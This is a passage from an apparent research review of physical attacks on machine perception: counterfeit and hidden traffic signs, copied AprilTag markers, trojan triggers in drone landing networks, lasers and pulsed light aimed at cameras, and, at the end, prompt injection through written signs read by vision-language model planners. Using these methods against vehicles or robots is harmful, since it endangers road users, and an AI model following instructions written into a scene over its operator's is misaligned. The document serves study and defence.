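If both kinds of attack have the same success rate per stretch, hiding a sign from a car that remembers signs is never easier than making one appear, even if the stretches aren't independent. Hiding has to work in every stretch, so its chance of success can't exceed its rate in the worst one. Making a sign appear has to work only once, so its chance of success can't be lower than its rate in the best one. Independence affects only the size of the gap between the two chances.

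Speed also matters, because a slower car passes through more stretches on the way to the sign. If a car can read a sign from 45 metres and needs one second to store it, the approach has about three stretches at 30 mph and about 20 at 5 mph. The one-second figure is only an illustration borrowed from the memory experiment, and the true time may be shorter.

| Success rate in each stretch | Hiding at 30 mph | Hiding at 5 mph | Appearing at 30 mph | Appearing at 5 mph |
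|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | almost 0% | 27% | 88% |
| 50% | 12.5% | almost 0% | 87.5% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 73% | 12% | 99.9% | almost 100% |

By this calculation, a test at 5 mph is about the hardest that a hiding attack could face. The 28 failures are therefore good evidence about slow traffic but weaker evidence about ordinary roads. Higher speed also blurs the camera image, which may weaken the pattern, so the net effect is hard to predict without a test at normal speeds. The effect of weather is also hard to predict, because Wang and colleagues drove only in sunshine, and the rates Jia and colleagues measured on a research detector changed considerably between sun, cloud and night.

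### Counterfeit signs on two brands

Wang and colleagues mainly tested hiding attacks on the cars themselves, and they based their view of appearing attacks on the reasoning about memory. Lead author Ningfei Wang said in a UC Irvine statement (2025) that memory makes it "much easier than we expected" to fake a stop sign.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, tested an appearing attack on cars from two leading, unnamed brands. Their patterns look like artwork to most people, but sign-recognition software classifies them as a particular sign. One of the cars could not read stop signs, so the main target was a 5 km/h speed limit sign. On another car they used a children-crossing sign. They drove past each arrangement ten times while someone in the back seat watched the dashboard and central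 display. After each run they moved the car away and checked that its memory had cleared, so that a leftover sign would not count as a success in the next run. The false sign appeared on the display in 97% of runs.

This fits the prediction that memory favours counterfeits, but it is not a controlled comparison with the 6.67% for hiding, because the cars, the signs and the method of designing the patterns were all different. The newer patterns also transferred much better than older ones. In digital tests on eight research detectors, they succeeded in 82.7% of images on average, compared with 17.0% for the appearing attack by Zhao and colleagues. Separating the effect of memory from that of a better pattern would require testing a hiding attack and an appearing attack of similar strength on the same car.

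A high rate per encounter is also a poor measure of how good a counterfeit is. If an encounter has five independent stretches, a pattern that works half the time succeeds at least once in 97% of encounters, and one that works 83% of the time does so in more than 99.9%. A carmaker that improved its detector enough to cut the rate per frame from 83% to 50% would hardly notice the difference on the road.

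Drivers would often not recognize the patterns that their cars detect as signs. Ma and colleagues showed images to 121 people and asked whether each contained a real sign of the given type. For the team's attack patterns, 21% said yes, compared with 90% for genuine signs. A driver who has seen no speed limit sign may not know why the dashboard shows 5 km/h.

Other recent research is less directly about production cars. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) presents a new patch attack on traffic signs, designed on a substitute model. *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) examines both attacks and defences in a driving simulator. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) uses physical hardware, but on experimental platforms. The tests by Wang and Ma and their colleagues remain the main recent evidence about production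 cars.

### From the display to the brakes

Most of these tests checked only the car's display or data network, and a car can display a sign without obeying it. In *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (2021), only one of three production cars, a BMW, could recognise fixed stop signs, and it did not act on them even with its driver assistance fully engaged. Hiding a stop sign from that car would have removed a symbol from the dashboard without changing how the car drove. In the McAfee test, by contrast, the Teslas used the speed-limit reading to help control their speed.

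UC Irvine's statement lists unintended emergency braking and speeding among the possible results of sign attacks, but the drives past altered signs did not measure either. How a car responds after displaying a sign depends on which function uses the reading, and the same car can use different functions for different signs.

Ma and colleagues tested braking in a simulator. Their counterfeit stop sign made the simulated car stop in all ten runs, while earlier appearing attacks never did. They attribute the difference mainly to range. On the road, a research detector recognised the older pattern by Zhao and colleagues only from about 15 metres, but recognised the new one from as far as 30. This exposes a weakness in the SysAA formula, which counts a false detection anywhere on the approach as a success. A car that first detects a false stop sign when nearly level with it may display the symbol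 but have no time to stop. An appearing attack that works only late in the approach is therefore less dangerous than the formula implies.

Sign readers also make mistakes without any attacker. The BMW in the 2021 study displayed a limit of 80 mph in a 30 mph urban area. It also failed to recognise a stop sign held by a school crossing guard, and in almost half of the attempts it mistook the guard for a small stationary vehicle. Carmakers therefore need protection against wrong readings even if no one attacks their cars, and a stored map of speed limits would catch many of these errors.

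The driver was still responsible for watching the road in all the cars tested, and a driver who sees a stop sign covered in stickers will normally brake whatever the dashboard shows. None of the teams tested a robotaxi, which has no driver to do this.

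## Copied and altered machine-readable markers

Computed patches fool the sign readers in cars by exploiting quirks in what those systems learned from example images. Most fiducial marker software instead follows fixed geometric rules and checks the result against a table of valid codes. An attacker can fool this software without finding a quirk, because an ordinary copy of a marker passes every check that the genuine one does.

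### From a printed square to a position

A typical square fiducial marker has a black border around a grid of small black and white squares, each representing one bit. It holds far less information than a QR code. As Olson explains in *AprilTag*, a person usually lines up the camera with a QR code, but a robot has to find a marker by itself, often at low resolution, in uneven light or at an odd angle.

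The detector that Wang and Olson describe in *AprilTag 2* works as follows:

1. It turns the image into pure black and white by comparing each pixel with the lightest and darkest values nearby. Because the comparison is local, the detector can cope with uneven lighting.
2. It groups touching pixels of the same colour into regions and traces the boundaries between black regions and white ones.
3. It fits four straight lines to each boundary and discards poor fits. Light switches, reflections and even single squares inside a marker can pass this test.
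4. From the four corners, it calculates how the flat marker maps onto the slanted shape in the image, which shows where each small square should appear. It reads each square as black or white and compares the bits, in all four rotations, with the valid codes.
5. If it finds a match, it reports the marker's identity number. The same mapping gives the marker's position and tilt relative to the camera.

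The last step also requires the camera's focal length and the marker's physical size. For a marker that directly faces the camera, the distance is

Z = f × L ÷ l

where f is the focal length in pixels, L is the real length of the marker's side and l is its length in the image, also in pixels. If the focal length is 800 pixels and a 30 cm marker appears 120 pixels wide, the marker is 2 metres away.

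### Where robots and drones use markers

A warehouse robot can store a map of every marker's location. When it reads a marker, it looks up that location and calculates its own position from it. In *YoloTag*, Raxit, Singh and Newaz (2024) used the same principle to fly a drone around a room of about 6 by 6 metres with eight AprilTags on the wall.

Drones also use markers for landing. Liang, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *GARL*, note that a drone returning to a charging box has to land within 10 cm of its target, but GPS is typically accurate only to within a metre. A single marker is awkward to use because it fills the camera's view as the drone descends. Krogius, Haggenmiller and Olson, in *Flexible Layouts for Fiducial Tags*, placed smaller markers inside a larger one. Together, the markers could be read by their drone's low-resolution camera from 16 metres down to 8 cm.

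*Adjustable AprilTags For Identity Secured Tasks* (Li, 2025) discusses a scheme in which a bus carries an AprilTag on its roof. Cameras at an intersection use the tag to pick out the bus among larger vehicles and tell the bus where it is. The robotic boats in *AprilTags 3D* (2020) show markers on screens and change the identity number to signal their own state to other robots. Olson mentions earlier work in which people held up cards to give a robot commands such as "follow me". Depending on the system, a forged marker could therefore give a machine a false position, identity or command.

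### Why error correction doesn't prevent copying

The Hamming distance between two codes is the number of bits in which they differ, so 1010 and 1001 have a Hamming distance of two. Designers of marker families choose codes that are far apart, so that dirt or blur is unlikely to turn one valid code into another. If every pair of codes differs in at least d bits, software can correct up to (d − 1) ÷ 2 wrong bits, rounded down, by choosing the nearest valid code.

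Each marker in the AprilTag family tag36h11 has 36 bits, and any two markers differ in at least 11 of them, so software could in theory correct up to five wrong bits. But correction also makes the software accept more patterns that aren't markers. Wang and Olson knew of no users who accepted more than two wrong bits, and most users accepted none.

The chance that a random pattern will pass is easy to calculate. The family has 587 codes. With up to two wrong bits allowed, each code accepts one exact pattern, 36 patterns with one wrong bit and 630 with two, or 667 in total. The software tries four rotations, and there are 2³⁶ possible patterns, so the chance is

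4 × 587 × 667 ÷ 2³⁶ ≈ 0.000023

or about 2 in 100,000. Wang and Olson give a theoretical rate of 0.000570%, a quarter of this figure, which is what the calculation gives without the four rotations.

Wang and Olson ran their detector on 421,049 photographs that contained no AprilTags. It found 13.6 million four-sided shapes and wrongly decoded six of them as tags, far fewer than the roughly 310 errors that random patterns would have produced. One reason is that real scenes aren't random. Everyday objects are more likely to resemble simple codes, such as an all-black square, and Olson had excluded those codes.

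None of this protects against a copy, which has a Hamming distance of zero from the original.

| Pattern inside the border | No bits corrected | Up to two bits corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Random pattern | Accepted about 3 times in 100 million | Accepted about 2 times in 100,000 |
| Genuine marker with two squares misread | Rejected | Accepted |
| Exact copy, clearly visible | Accepted | Accepted |

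Error correction slightly helps a forger, since a copy with two faulty squares still works. The codes aren't secret, and the APRIL Robotics Laboratory, which develops AprilTag, tells users they can make markers on an ordinary printer. According to the library's documentation on ROS Index, the developers now recommend a newer family, tagStandard41h12, which has 2,115 codes of 41 bits. A random pattern has a calculated chance of about 3 in a million of being accepted as one of these codes, but a copy is accepted as readily as before.

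A large Hamming distance between markers makes it harder to repaint one as another. In tag36h11, with two-bit correction, a forger would have to change at least nine of the 36 squares. With fewer changes, the marker either keeps its original number or becomes unreadable. But a forger can instead put a new marker over the old one, a possibility that *Linking Physical Objects to Their Digital Twins via Fiducial Markers* (2021) raises.

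### Duplicates, moved markers, covered markers and wrong sizes

A warehouse robot that reads a copy of marker 12 looks up marker 12 on its map and calculates its position as if it were near the original. If both prints are in the same image, the detector can report both, and a program that checks for repeated numbers will detect the conflict. If they are in different aisles, no single image shows both, so the robot would have to compare its new position with where it was a moment ago to detect the copy.

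Moving a genuine marker causes the same error without duplicating a marker's number. Other visible markers can help reveal the move. Raxit and colleagues calculate the drone's position from all visible markers together by minimizing the squared differences between the expected and observed corner positions. This averages out small, independent errors, but a misplaced marker causes a large error that can shift the whole estimate unless the software identifies and discards that marker.

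Covering part of a marker usually prevents a robot from detecting it at all. In *BlobBoards*, Pritts, Sauer and colleagues (2026) photographed panels of markers at distances of 1 to 3 metres and then covered part of each marker digitally. Covering 10% cut the detection rate from 74% to 11% for AprilTag and from 58% to 23% for ArUco. At 20%, the software detected no AprilTags. The digital cover always crossed the marker's border, which is the worst case for a detector that first looks for a complete four-sided outline.

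This weakness is partly a deliberate trade-off. The original AprilTag detector could bridge gaps in the border, but Wang and Olson dropped that ability because users seldom needed it, and it took extra time and produced more false detections. Pritts and colleagues' own marker, a dense field of blurred dots, has no border, and their software still found 69% of these markers when half of each was covered. It took about two seconds per image on a graphics processor, compared with a tenth of a second for AprilTag on an ordinary processor. *quARtet Marker* (2026) combines several tags in one object, so that the software can fall back on those still visible. Both designs protect against obstruction, but a fixed print of either could presumably be copied like any other printed marker.

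A marker of the wrong size still decodes correctly but gives a false distance. The software calculates distance from the marker size in its settings, so a print at half that size appears twice as far away as it is. In the earlier example, a 15 cm copy of the 30 cm marker at 2 metres would appear 60 pixels wide, and the software would report a distance of 4 metres. The estimated sideways position also doubles. A drone using that estimate alone would overestimate its height. Users can cause the same error by accident. Universal Robots' *AprilTag Detection*, a guide for robot arms, tells users to print the markers at actual size and to change the size setting if they print them at a different size.

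### Failures without an attacker

Markers also give wrong positions when nobody has tampered with them. A small, flat square tilted slightly one way looks almost the same as one tilted equally the other way. Up close, the nearer edge looks longer, which shows the direction of the tilt, but from far away the difference may be too small for the camera to resolve. The software may then choose the wrong tilt, a problem known as orientation ambiguity.

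Springer and Kyas (2022), in *Evaluation of Orientation Ambiguity and Detection Rate in April Tag and WhyCode*, measured how often orientation ambiguity would disturb a landing drone. They moved a camera by hand around 30 cm markers in 33 videos and counted sudden jumps in the position a drone would have tried to reach. Jumps made up 2.6% of readings for one AprilTag family and 16.1% for a smaller one. During a jump, the camera appeared to switch from one side of the marker to the other. A drone with a fixed camera pointing straight down can avoid the problem by using the marker's position and ignoring its tilt.

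Pritts and colleagues found the same effect with modern detectors, counting 124 AprilTag and 152 ArUco readings with orientation errors of more than 10 degrees. Three of the AprilTag errors occurred at 1 metre and 94 at 3 metres. Treating every sudden jump as an attack would therefore raise many false alarms, and a relocated marker might not cause a jump.

Liang and colleagues searched for other landing failures in a simulator, using a program that varied the weather, the light, the marker's position and the movements of people, dogs and birds. They counted a failure when the drone hit something or landed more than 1.5 metres from the marker's centre. The most advanced of their three landing systems failed in 20.6% of 400 scenarios on one map and 17.1% on another. Those scenarios were selected to cause failures, but the system also failed in about 9% of randomly generated ones.

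In one simulated flight, a drone that should have landed on marker 0 landed on marker 3. In outdoor tests with a real drone, the system lost the marker when a branch covered part of it, and mistook a person in a black hoodie for a marker. That system used a neural network to find markers, as did two of the three systems in the simulations. Neural networks can find small or blurred markers that rule-based detectors miss, but a network that recognises a marker by its general appearance loses the protection of the code table, whose valid 36-bit codes a hoodie has almost no chance of matching.

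### Changing the camera image

Most published attacks on marker-guided drones do not alter the printed marker itself. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) distinguishes digital spoofing, which changes the image stream before it reaches the software, from physical spoofing, which changes what the camera sees.

*Stealthy Perception-based Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Khazraei, Meng and Pajic, 2023) describes a digital attack, tested in a simulator, on a drone that followed or landed on a moving ground vehicle by watching an ArUco marker on it. The attacker could replace the camera images and the readings from the drone's GPS and motion sensors. The false images showed the same marker in a slightly different place and at a different size, so the marker software worked correctly but calculated the wrong position.

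The drone went up to 3 metres off course when following the vehicle and 1 metre off when landing, at which point the vehicle left the camera's view. Two alarm programs compared the sensor data with the drone's expected motion. Over ten runs of each task, they raised the alarm around 1% of the time, about as often as without an attack. They missed the attack because the false images and sensor readings agreed with each other.

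The alarms worked much better when the attacker changed only the images. In one of the two tasks, they detected a 20 cm deviation 1% to 5% of the time. They detected a deviation of 40 cm in 42% or 79% of cases, depending on the alarm program, and always detected deviations of 60 cm or more. In the other task, they detected a 50 cm deviation 67% or 81% of the time. Independent motion sensors are therefore a useful check on a camera, as long as the attacker can't falsify them too.

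These results don't directly apply to a forged print. A physical print in the wrong place produces images that change exactly as they should when the drone moves, whereas a false image contradicts the drone's real motion. Motion sensors alone therefore can't reveal that the print is misplaced. A drone that knows the pad's coordinates can compare them with its GPS position, but GPS accurate to a metre can't confirm a landing position to within 10 cm.

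### Triggers planted during training

An attacker who can tamper with a neural network's training data can also add a small pattern, called a trigger, to some of the training images and give those images wrong labels. The trained network works normally until the trigger appears. Unlike an adversarial patch, which exploits weaknesses a network already has, a trigger works because the network learned to respond to it from the altered images.

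Ahmari, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Study of Trojan Vulnerabilities in UAV Autonomous Landing*, tried this with a network that classifies landing pads. They filmed pads from a drone, extracted more than 5,000 images and digitally added triggers to some of them. The network's accuracy was 96.4% on clean images and 73.3% on images with the trigger. They report no test of an untampered network on the altered images, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from the planted association and how much from the trigger making the pads harder to recognize. They also didn't fly a drone under the network's control during an attack.

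Attackers can plant a trigger in a neural network that a landing system uses to recognise pads or find markers. This can happen before the drone flies, when a company collects training images or downloads a model from someone else. A rule-based marker decoder can't be attacked this way because it has no training data.

### Closed sites and public places

Li argues that forgery is unlikely to be a problem in a closed warehouse, where the operator controls every marker, but can't be neglected in public places. The operator of a closed site can list all its markers, inspect them and investigate any that appear twice. A dishonest employee or a worker who reprints the wrong label could still introduce a bad marker, but fewer people could be responsible and the error would be easier to trace.

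A marker on a bus roof has no such protection. Anyone can photograph it from a bridge or an upper window, and the roadside cameras must process every passing vehicle. Li points out that AprilTags are normally so distinctive that mistakes are rare, but this depends on nobody else displaying the same tag. He proposes replacing the printed tag with an electronic one that can change its code. Delivery drones face a similar problem if they land on markers in customers' gardens, while a charging box on a fenced roof is partly protected.

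Very little measured evidence exists of forgery in the field. Li describes the threat but reports no experiment. *Linking Physical Objects to Their Digital Twins via Fiducial Markers* suggests that fake markers could mislead a robot's navigation, but leaves a full security analysis to future work. Khazraei and colleagues changed simulated images, and Liang and colleagues studied accidents. A search of the research literature found no field test in which someone put a forged printed marker in front of a working robot or drone and counted how often the machine was misled. Companies may have run such tests without publishing them, and warehouse operators may have records of incidents.

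A clear copy of a marker contains the same bits as the original, so there is little need to field-test whether a robot can decode it. However, nobody seems to have measured how often a robot acts on the copy when its map, its wheel sensors or the other markers in view contradict it.

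## Traffic lights, emergency lights and light aimed at cameras

Traffic lights change all day, unlike printed markers, which stay the same until someone replaces them. A car therefore can't treat a sudden switch from red to green as suspicious, and a stored map can't show which lamp is on. Unless the light also sends a signed radio message, the car has to rely on its camera.

### Finding the lamp and reading its colour

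*Rolling Colors* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, reads a traffic light. One neural network draws a box around each light in the image, and a second scores the contents of each box as red, yellow, green or black. Apollo reports the highest-scoring colour if its score passes a threshold. Otherwise it reports black to mark the result as uncertain. Some other systems use a single network that detects red lights and green lights as different kinds of object.

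The car also has to choose the light that applies to its own lane. According to *Fool the Stoplight* (Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues, 2025), Apollo uses the mapped positions of traffic lights to decide which parts of the image to search. A car that is wrong about its own position may search the wrong part. Yan and colleagues mention an earlier attack that exploited this.

A camera image of a traffic light contains few cues to the light's state. In one of the four public image collections that Pavlitska and colleagues used, the average light measured 11 by 23 pixels, or about eight pixels of height for each of three stacked lamps. The only cues are which lamp is on and what colour it is, whereas a damaged stop sign may still be recognisable by its shape or its word. Many LED lamps also flicker too fast for people to notice, so a short exposure can record a working lamp as dark.

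### Printed patches near traffic lights

Pavlitska and colleagues tested whether a printed patch near a traffic light could make a detector report the wrong colour. They designed the patches with full knowledge of the networks. A typical patch only has to lower the score of the right answer, but these also had to keep the detector's box in place while changing its label. They focused on changing colours because a car with a map can detect that a light is missing, and because false lights tend to appear in implausible places.

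They first added patches digitally to images from the four collections and ran two detectors, YOLOv7 and YOLOv8, on the patched images. The patches made the detectors classify red lights as green in many scenes. The attack worked best on the collection with the fewest categories. On two others, the patches sometimes made the detectors miss the light or detect false ones instead. YOLOv7 was slightly more vulnerable than YOLOv8. The study illustrates these findings with example images but gives no success rates.

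The researchers then photographed a portable traffic light of the kind used at roadworks, from 2 to 10 metres away. One patch had made the detector report a green light in the digital test, but the printed version only stopped it from reporting red. The difference matters a lot because a car has reason to slow down if the light is missing and to keep going if it is green.

The last test used a research car driving itself on a closed site in Karlsruhe, Germany. Its software, ATLAS, combines detections from several cameras with a detailed map and with earlier images. The team reports only red-to-green attacks from these drives, again without counting successes. Under a bright, clear sky, the patch slightly lowered the software's confidence but never changed the colour. Under cloud it sometimes turned red to green, and the car then carried on towards the red light without slowing down. Closer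 than 7 metres, the software sometimes recovered the right colour and lost it again, so the car alternated between keeping its speed and braking hard. Within 2 metres it always saw red, but by then it could only stop beyond the line, inside the junction. (The paper also gives the range of the test as 1 to 7 metres, which doesn't fit its account of what happened further away.)

ATLAS blocked several other attacks. It discarded false lights, and when a patch hid a real one, it reported the state as unknown. At junctions with several lights for the same lane, a patch at one light had no effect because the software relied on the unaffected light. The extra lights protected the car, though they were probably installed to help drivers whose view of the first was blocked.

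### How a camera builds an image

Attacks with light exploit how cameras record images. A camera sensor collects light for a short time, called the exposure, and too much light saturates the sensor, leaving a white area with no detail. Software then adjusts brightness and colour across the whole image, so a strong light in one corner can change how everything else looks.

Most cameras in vehicles use a rolling shutter, which exposes the rows of the image one after another. A light that switches on and off quickly affects only the rows being exposed while it is on, so each flash leaves a stripe in the image.

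Many cameras take several exposures in quick succession and merge them, a technique called high dynamic range (HDR) imaging. The short exposures keep detail in bright areas and the long ones keep it in shadows. In one sensor design, the longest exposure lasts more than 60 times as long as the shortest. Merging relies on the lighting staying the same throughout. If the lighting changes, the exposures no longer match, and the merged image can contain errors that appear in no single exposure.

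Camera sensors also respond to near-infrared light, which people can't see. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026), a study of infrared attacks on sign classifiers, notes that this light shows up in images as red, purple or magenta. Most cameras have a filter that blocks it, but some carmakers leave the filter out to improve night vision.

### A laser aimed at a moving car

Yan and colleagues shone a laser into rolling-shutter cameras to put a coloured stripe across the traffic light in the image. They tested five cameras with two open-source recognition systems. With everything stationary, the attack turned red to green in 20.5% of trials and green to red in 45%. The most vulnerable camera had a sensor model that they believe Tesla uses, and its rates were 30% and 86% respectively. In roughly another third of trials, the system failed to detect the light, but a car with a map could notice that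 it was missing.

Attacking a moving car is much harder. The researchers first put the laser inside the car, where it always pointed at the camera, so that they could test the attack without having to aim. They drove at 5 to 20 km/h, and the attack changed the recognised colour over consecutive frames in 23 of 27 drives (85%). They then moved the laser to the roadside, 40 to 80 metres from the car, where a person tracked the camera by hand. The person kept the beam on the lens in 77 of 88 drives, but the recognition system misidentified the colour in only 25 of the 88 (28%).

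| Test | Red read as green | Green read as red |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary, average of all cameras and both systems | 20.5% of trials | 45% of trials |
| Moving car, laser at the roadside | 16 of 38 drives (42%) | 9 of 50 drives (18%) |

The two tests differ on which change is easier, so neither reliably shows which mistake a real car is more likely to make. Yan and colleagues attribute the lower overall rate on the road to unsteady aim. The attacker also needs a clear line of sight, must know the camera's frame rate, and can't see where the stripe lands. A wide stripe is more likely to cover the traffic light, but may also disrupt car and lane detection and so trigger an alarm. The beam can injure the eyes of people in the car. Someone who puts up a counterfeit sign has none of these difficulties and can leave before any car arrives.

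When the researchers replayed their most successful attacks in a driving simulator, the simulated car began to brake or move off within half a second of a false signal change. In some runs it drove through a red light and hit other traffic. At least for the most successful attacks, a short deception can therefore be enough to cause a crash.

They propose changing the shutter so that the camera exposes its rows in random order or starts each image at a random row. In a simulation, random order scattered the stripe over the whole image. A random starting row would make the stripe jump around, so it would rarely cover the light in consecutive frames. Both changes require a new sensor design, so they can't help cars already on the road. *Blinded by the Beam* (Solanki, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) proposes a real-time defence against misleading laser patterns.

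### Light aimed at the signal or sign

An attacker who shines light at the traffic light itself doesn't have to follow a car. *On the Vulnerability of Traffic Light Recognition Systems to Laser Illumination Attacks* (Bhupathiraju, Sato and colleagues, 2024) found that the reflectors inside a traffic light scatter laser light, which makes a lamp look lit to a camera. The attack worked from up to 25 metres away and could affect both working lights and lights that were switched off. In a controlled test with movement, recognition models misread green 100% of the time and red 86%. The tests used incandescent traffic lights, so the result may not apply to LED ones. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, the study tested only how the models classified a light's colour, not whether a detector would find the light.

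Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Reflections*, shone an infrared laser at road signs. Drivers can't see the reflection, but cameras without an infrared filter pick it up. The researchers recorded signs from a car travelling at up to 13 km/h, starting 12 metres away. Sign classifiers misclassified at least 80.5% of the frames, by day and by night. The researchers assumed that the attacker could test patterns on the recognition model beforehand and see its outputs. They didn't test the attack in strong sunshine, where they expect it to fail at the laser power they used.

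These rates are measured per frame, and every frame was recorded too close to the sign for a car at 30 mph to stop. A car with spatial memorization might already have stored the sign before getting that close. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) reports average success above 90% from almost all the camera positions it tested around a sign, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on one viewpoint.

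Flickering visible light can also put stripes on a camera's image of a sign, though people looking at the sign can't see them. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) presents an attack that made a recognition system misread the sign in up to 94% of frames as a vehicle passed. The attacker doesn't have to hit the lens but must time the light to suit the camera and the vehicle's movement, so some of the difficulty of targeting a particular car remains.

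An infrared filter would block the infrared attacks but worsen night vision. As an alternative, Sato and colleagues built a detector that looks for the grainy pattern laser light makes when it reflects off a rough surface. It caught 96% of attacked images by day and 92% at night, and wrongly flagged 2.7% of normal images by day and 6.7% at night. At 20 images a second, the night-time rate would produce more than one false alarm per second while a normal sign was in view, so a car would have to wait for several warnings in a row before acting on them.

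### Pulsed light and merged exposures

Domeke, Kühr and colleagues tested in *Lights, Camera, Attack* (2026) whether pulsed light could corrupt images by making an HDR camera's exposures inconsistent with each other. They used eight cameras, including a phone, a home security camera and a driver-assistance device. To separate the effects of timing and brightness, they compared the pulses with a steady light of the same measured intensity and with a randomly flashing light.

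The security camera, a Wyze, gave the clearest result. Steady light and random flashing made its picture brighter, but the pulses made it darker than it was with no added light. About a third of its frames were at least 80% darker than under steady light. The camera switched on its own night lighting in all ten trials with pulses and in none of the 20 trials with the other two lights. On an iPhone 16 Pro, half the frames were at least 80% darker than under steady light, and a quarter were at least 80% darker than under random flashing. Most of the other cameras produced brighter images or lost contrast in places.

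Merging exposures can't explain all of this, because one camera that didn't merge them still recorded 27% of its frames at less than half their brightness under steady light. But few of that camera's frames were almost black, so the most severe failures do seem to be linked to merging.

In simulation, the attack weakened sharply beyond about 10 metres and caused severe darkening only at night. By day, it changed brightness by less than about 8%, even at the closest settings.

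The only test with a car used a comma 3X, a commercial device that runs the open-source driver-assistance software OpenPilot. The car was parked and the light was 3 metres away. The area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23% of frames, while a speed-limit sign and a pedestrian became brighter and the picture filled with glare. OpenPilot normally displays a green path when the road is clear and a red one when something blocks it, but under the pulses it displayed neither. Domeke and colleagues couldn't see the software's internal results, and because the car was parked, they couldn't tell whether it would have braked.

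The researchers suggest comparing the exposures before merging them and discarding any that don't match the others. In simulated night scenes, this method rejected the corrupted exposure in all 756 cases and never rejected a clean one. The typical error in brightness fell from 60% to 13%. The simulation always corrupted only the longest of the three exposures, which made the problem easier. The prototype also took 109 milliseconds per image, more than twice the time available at 20 images a second, although the researchers hadn't optimised it. Cameras that capture bright and dark areas at the same moment avoid the timing gap.

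### Projected images

A projector can create a signal where there is no object. Researchers have projected a picture of a person onto the ground and, in the drone test described earlier, a road sign that a commercial driver-assistance unit detected as real. Sato and colleagues point out that projections work mainly in the dark, because daylight washes them out. A laser rangefinder would expose a projected person, because it would measure only the road surface, but it wouldn't expose a false sign projected onto a real board.

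*Secure Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) proposes a defense against patterns projected onto real signs. The method uses several views of the sign to reconstruct the parts altered by the light, then passes the repaired image to the recognition model. It improved average accuracy by 54.8% across three widely used models. Because it restores a real sign, it doesn't address a projected person or a sign that exists only as light.

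### Emergency lights without an attacker

Ordinary flashing lights can also interfere with detection. US regulators investigated 16 crashes in which Teslas with Autopilot engaged hit parked emergency vehicles. Distracted drivers were a main cause, but Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) asked in *PaniCar* whether the lights might also have made the vehicles harder to detect.

They filmed a car with emergency lights on its roof, using cameras from seven commercial driver-assistance systems, and ran four open-source detectors on the footage. The software ignores objects whose confidence score, from 0 to 1, falls below a threshold. In video from a Tesla Model 3, the car scored steadily above 0.9 with the lights off. With them on, the score fluctuated, and for three of the detectors it dropped below 0.4. In two frames chosen as an example, one detector's score was 0.98 with the lights off and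 0.03 with them on.

The scores rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, in time with the lights. Feldman and colleagues conclude that glare changes the car's colours in the image, making it look less like the cars the detectors were trained on. The effect was strongest in the dark and varied with the equipment. One set of blue lights barely affected the Faster R-CNN detector, but with a red and blue set, the car scored below 0.4 in about 20% of frames.

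Adding a tracker didn't steady the scores, but a car wouldn't necessarily lose track of the vehicle ahead. One flash cycle lasts about 0.8 seconds, or 15 images at 20 a second, and the tracker setting described earlier allows 40 consecutive misses. The greater danger may be at the start, before the tracker has registered the vehicle.

The proposed remedy, Caracetamol, works in four steps:

1. A neural network removes the glare from the image.
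2. A copy of the car's detector, retrained on night scenes with added emergency lights, examines the cleaned image.
3. The original detector examines the unaltered image, so that the car loses none of its usual detections.
4. The software combines both sets of results.

Feldman and colleagues tested the first two steps on online videos of emergency vehicles at work.

| Detector | Average confidence before | Average confidence after | Lowest confidence before | Lowest confidence after |
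|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| SSD | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

Retraining alone raised Faster R-CNN's average confidence to 0.80, so removing the glare added almost nothing. YOLOv3 reached only 0.54 with retraining alone and needed glare removal as well. The glare remover took about 5 milliseconds per image on a desktop graphics processor, which is fast enough for driving. However, the study reports confidence only for vehicles that were really there. A detector that has learned to be more confident around flashing lights may also report vehicles that don't exist, and the study doesn't measure how often that happens.

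### Commercial products and research software

Feldman and colleagues used commercial products only to record video. They had no access to Tesla's detectors and say the causes of the real crashes may differ from what they found. The US road safety regulator told them it knew of some driver-assistance systems that hadn't responded properly to flashing emergency lights. This supports the general concern but not any particular explanation. The other studies also combine commercial and research components.

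| Study | Commercial part | Research or open-source part | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlitska and colleagues | Portable traffic light | Detectors and driving software | Research car driving itself |
| Yan and colleagues | Cameras | Traffic-light recognition | Car at up to 20 km/h |
| Sato and colleagues | Camera sensors | Sign recognition | Car at up to 13 km/h |
| Domeke and colleagues | Cameras and a driver-assistance device | OpenPilot software | Parked car |
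| Feldman and colleagues | Cameras | Detectors | Stationary car with emergency lights |

None of these tests measured how a production car's own software reads a traffic light under attack. Only the Karlsruhe test showed a real car acting on a false colour, and its designers knew the detector they were attacking. Carmakers could repeat the tests on their own software far more easily than outsiders, since they can log each stage's output and see whether the camera, the detector or the planner failed.

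## Written instructions and vision-language models

An ordinary sign-recognition system recognises a fixed list of road signs and ignores other roadside text. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, can read a handwritten notice and work out what it means for the current task. This helps at roadworks, where a worker's sign may contradict the map. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz et al., 2025) mentions videos of self-driving cars struggling in such situations.

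Because a vision-language model can read text in its surroundings, a stranger can give a robot instructions by writing on a sign. The robot's planner is typically a single model that receives the operator's instruction as text and the camera's view as an image, and turns both into a plan. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) point out in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* that writing in the scene reaches the model as pixels, with no record of who wrote it. The model has to infer whether a notice is a warning to obey, an advertisement to ignore or a trap. Attacks on this weakness are a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into material the model reads so that the model follows them instead of its operator's.

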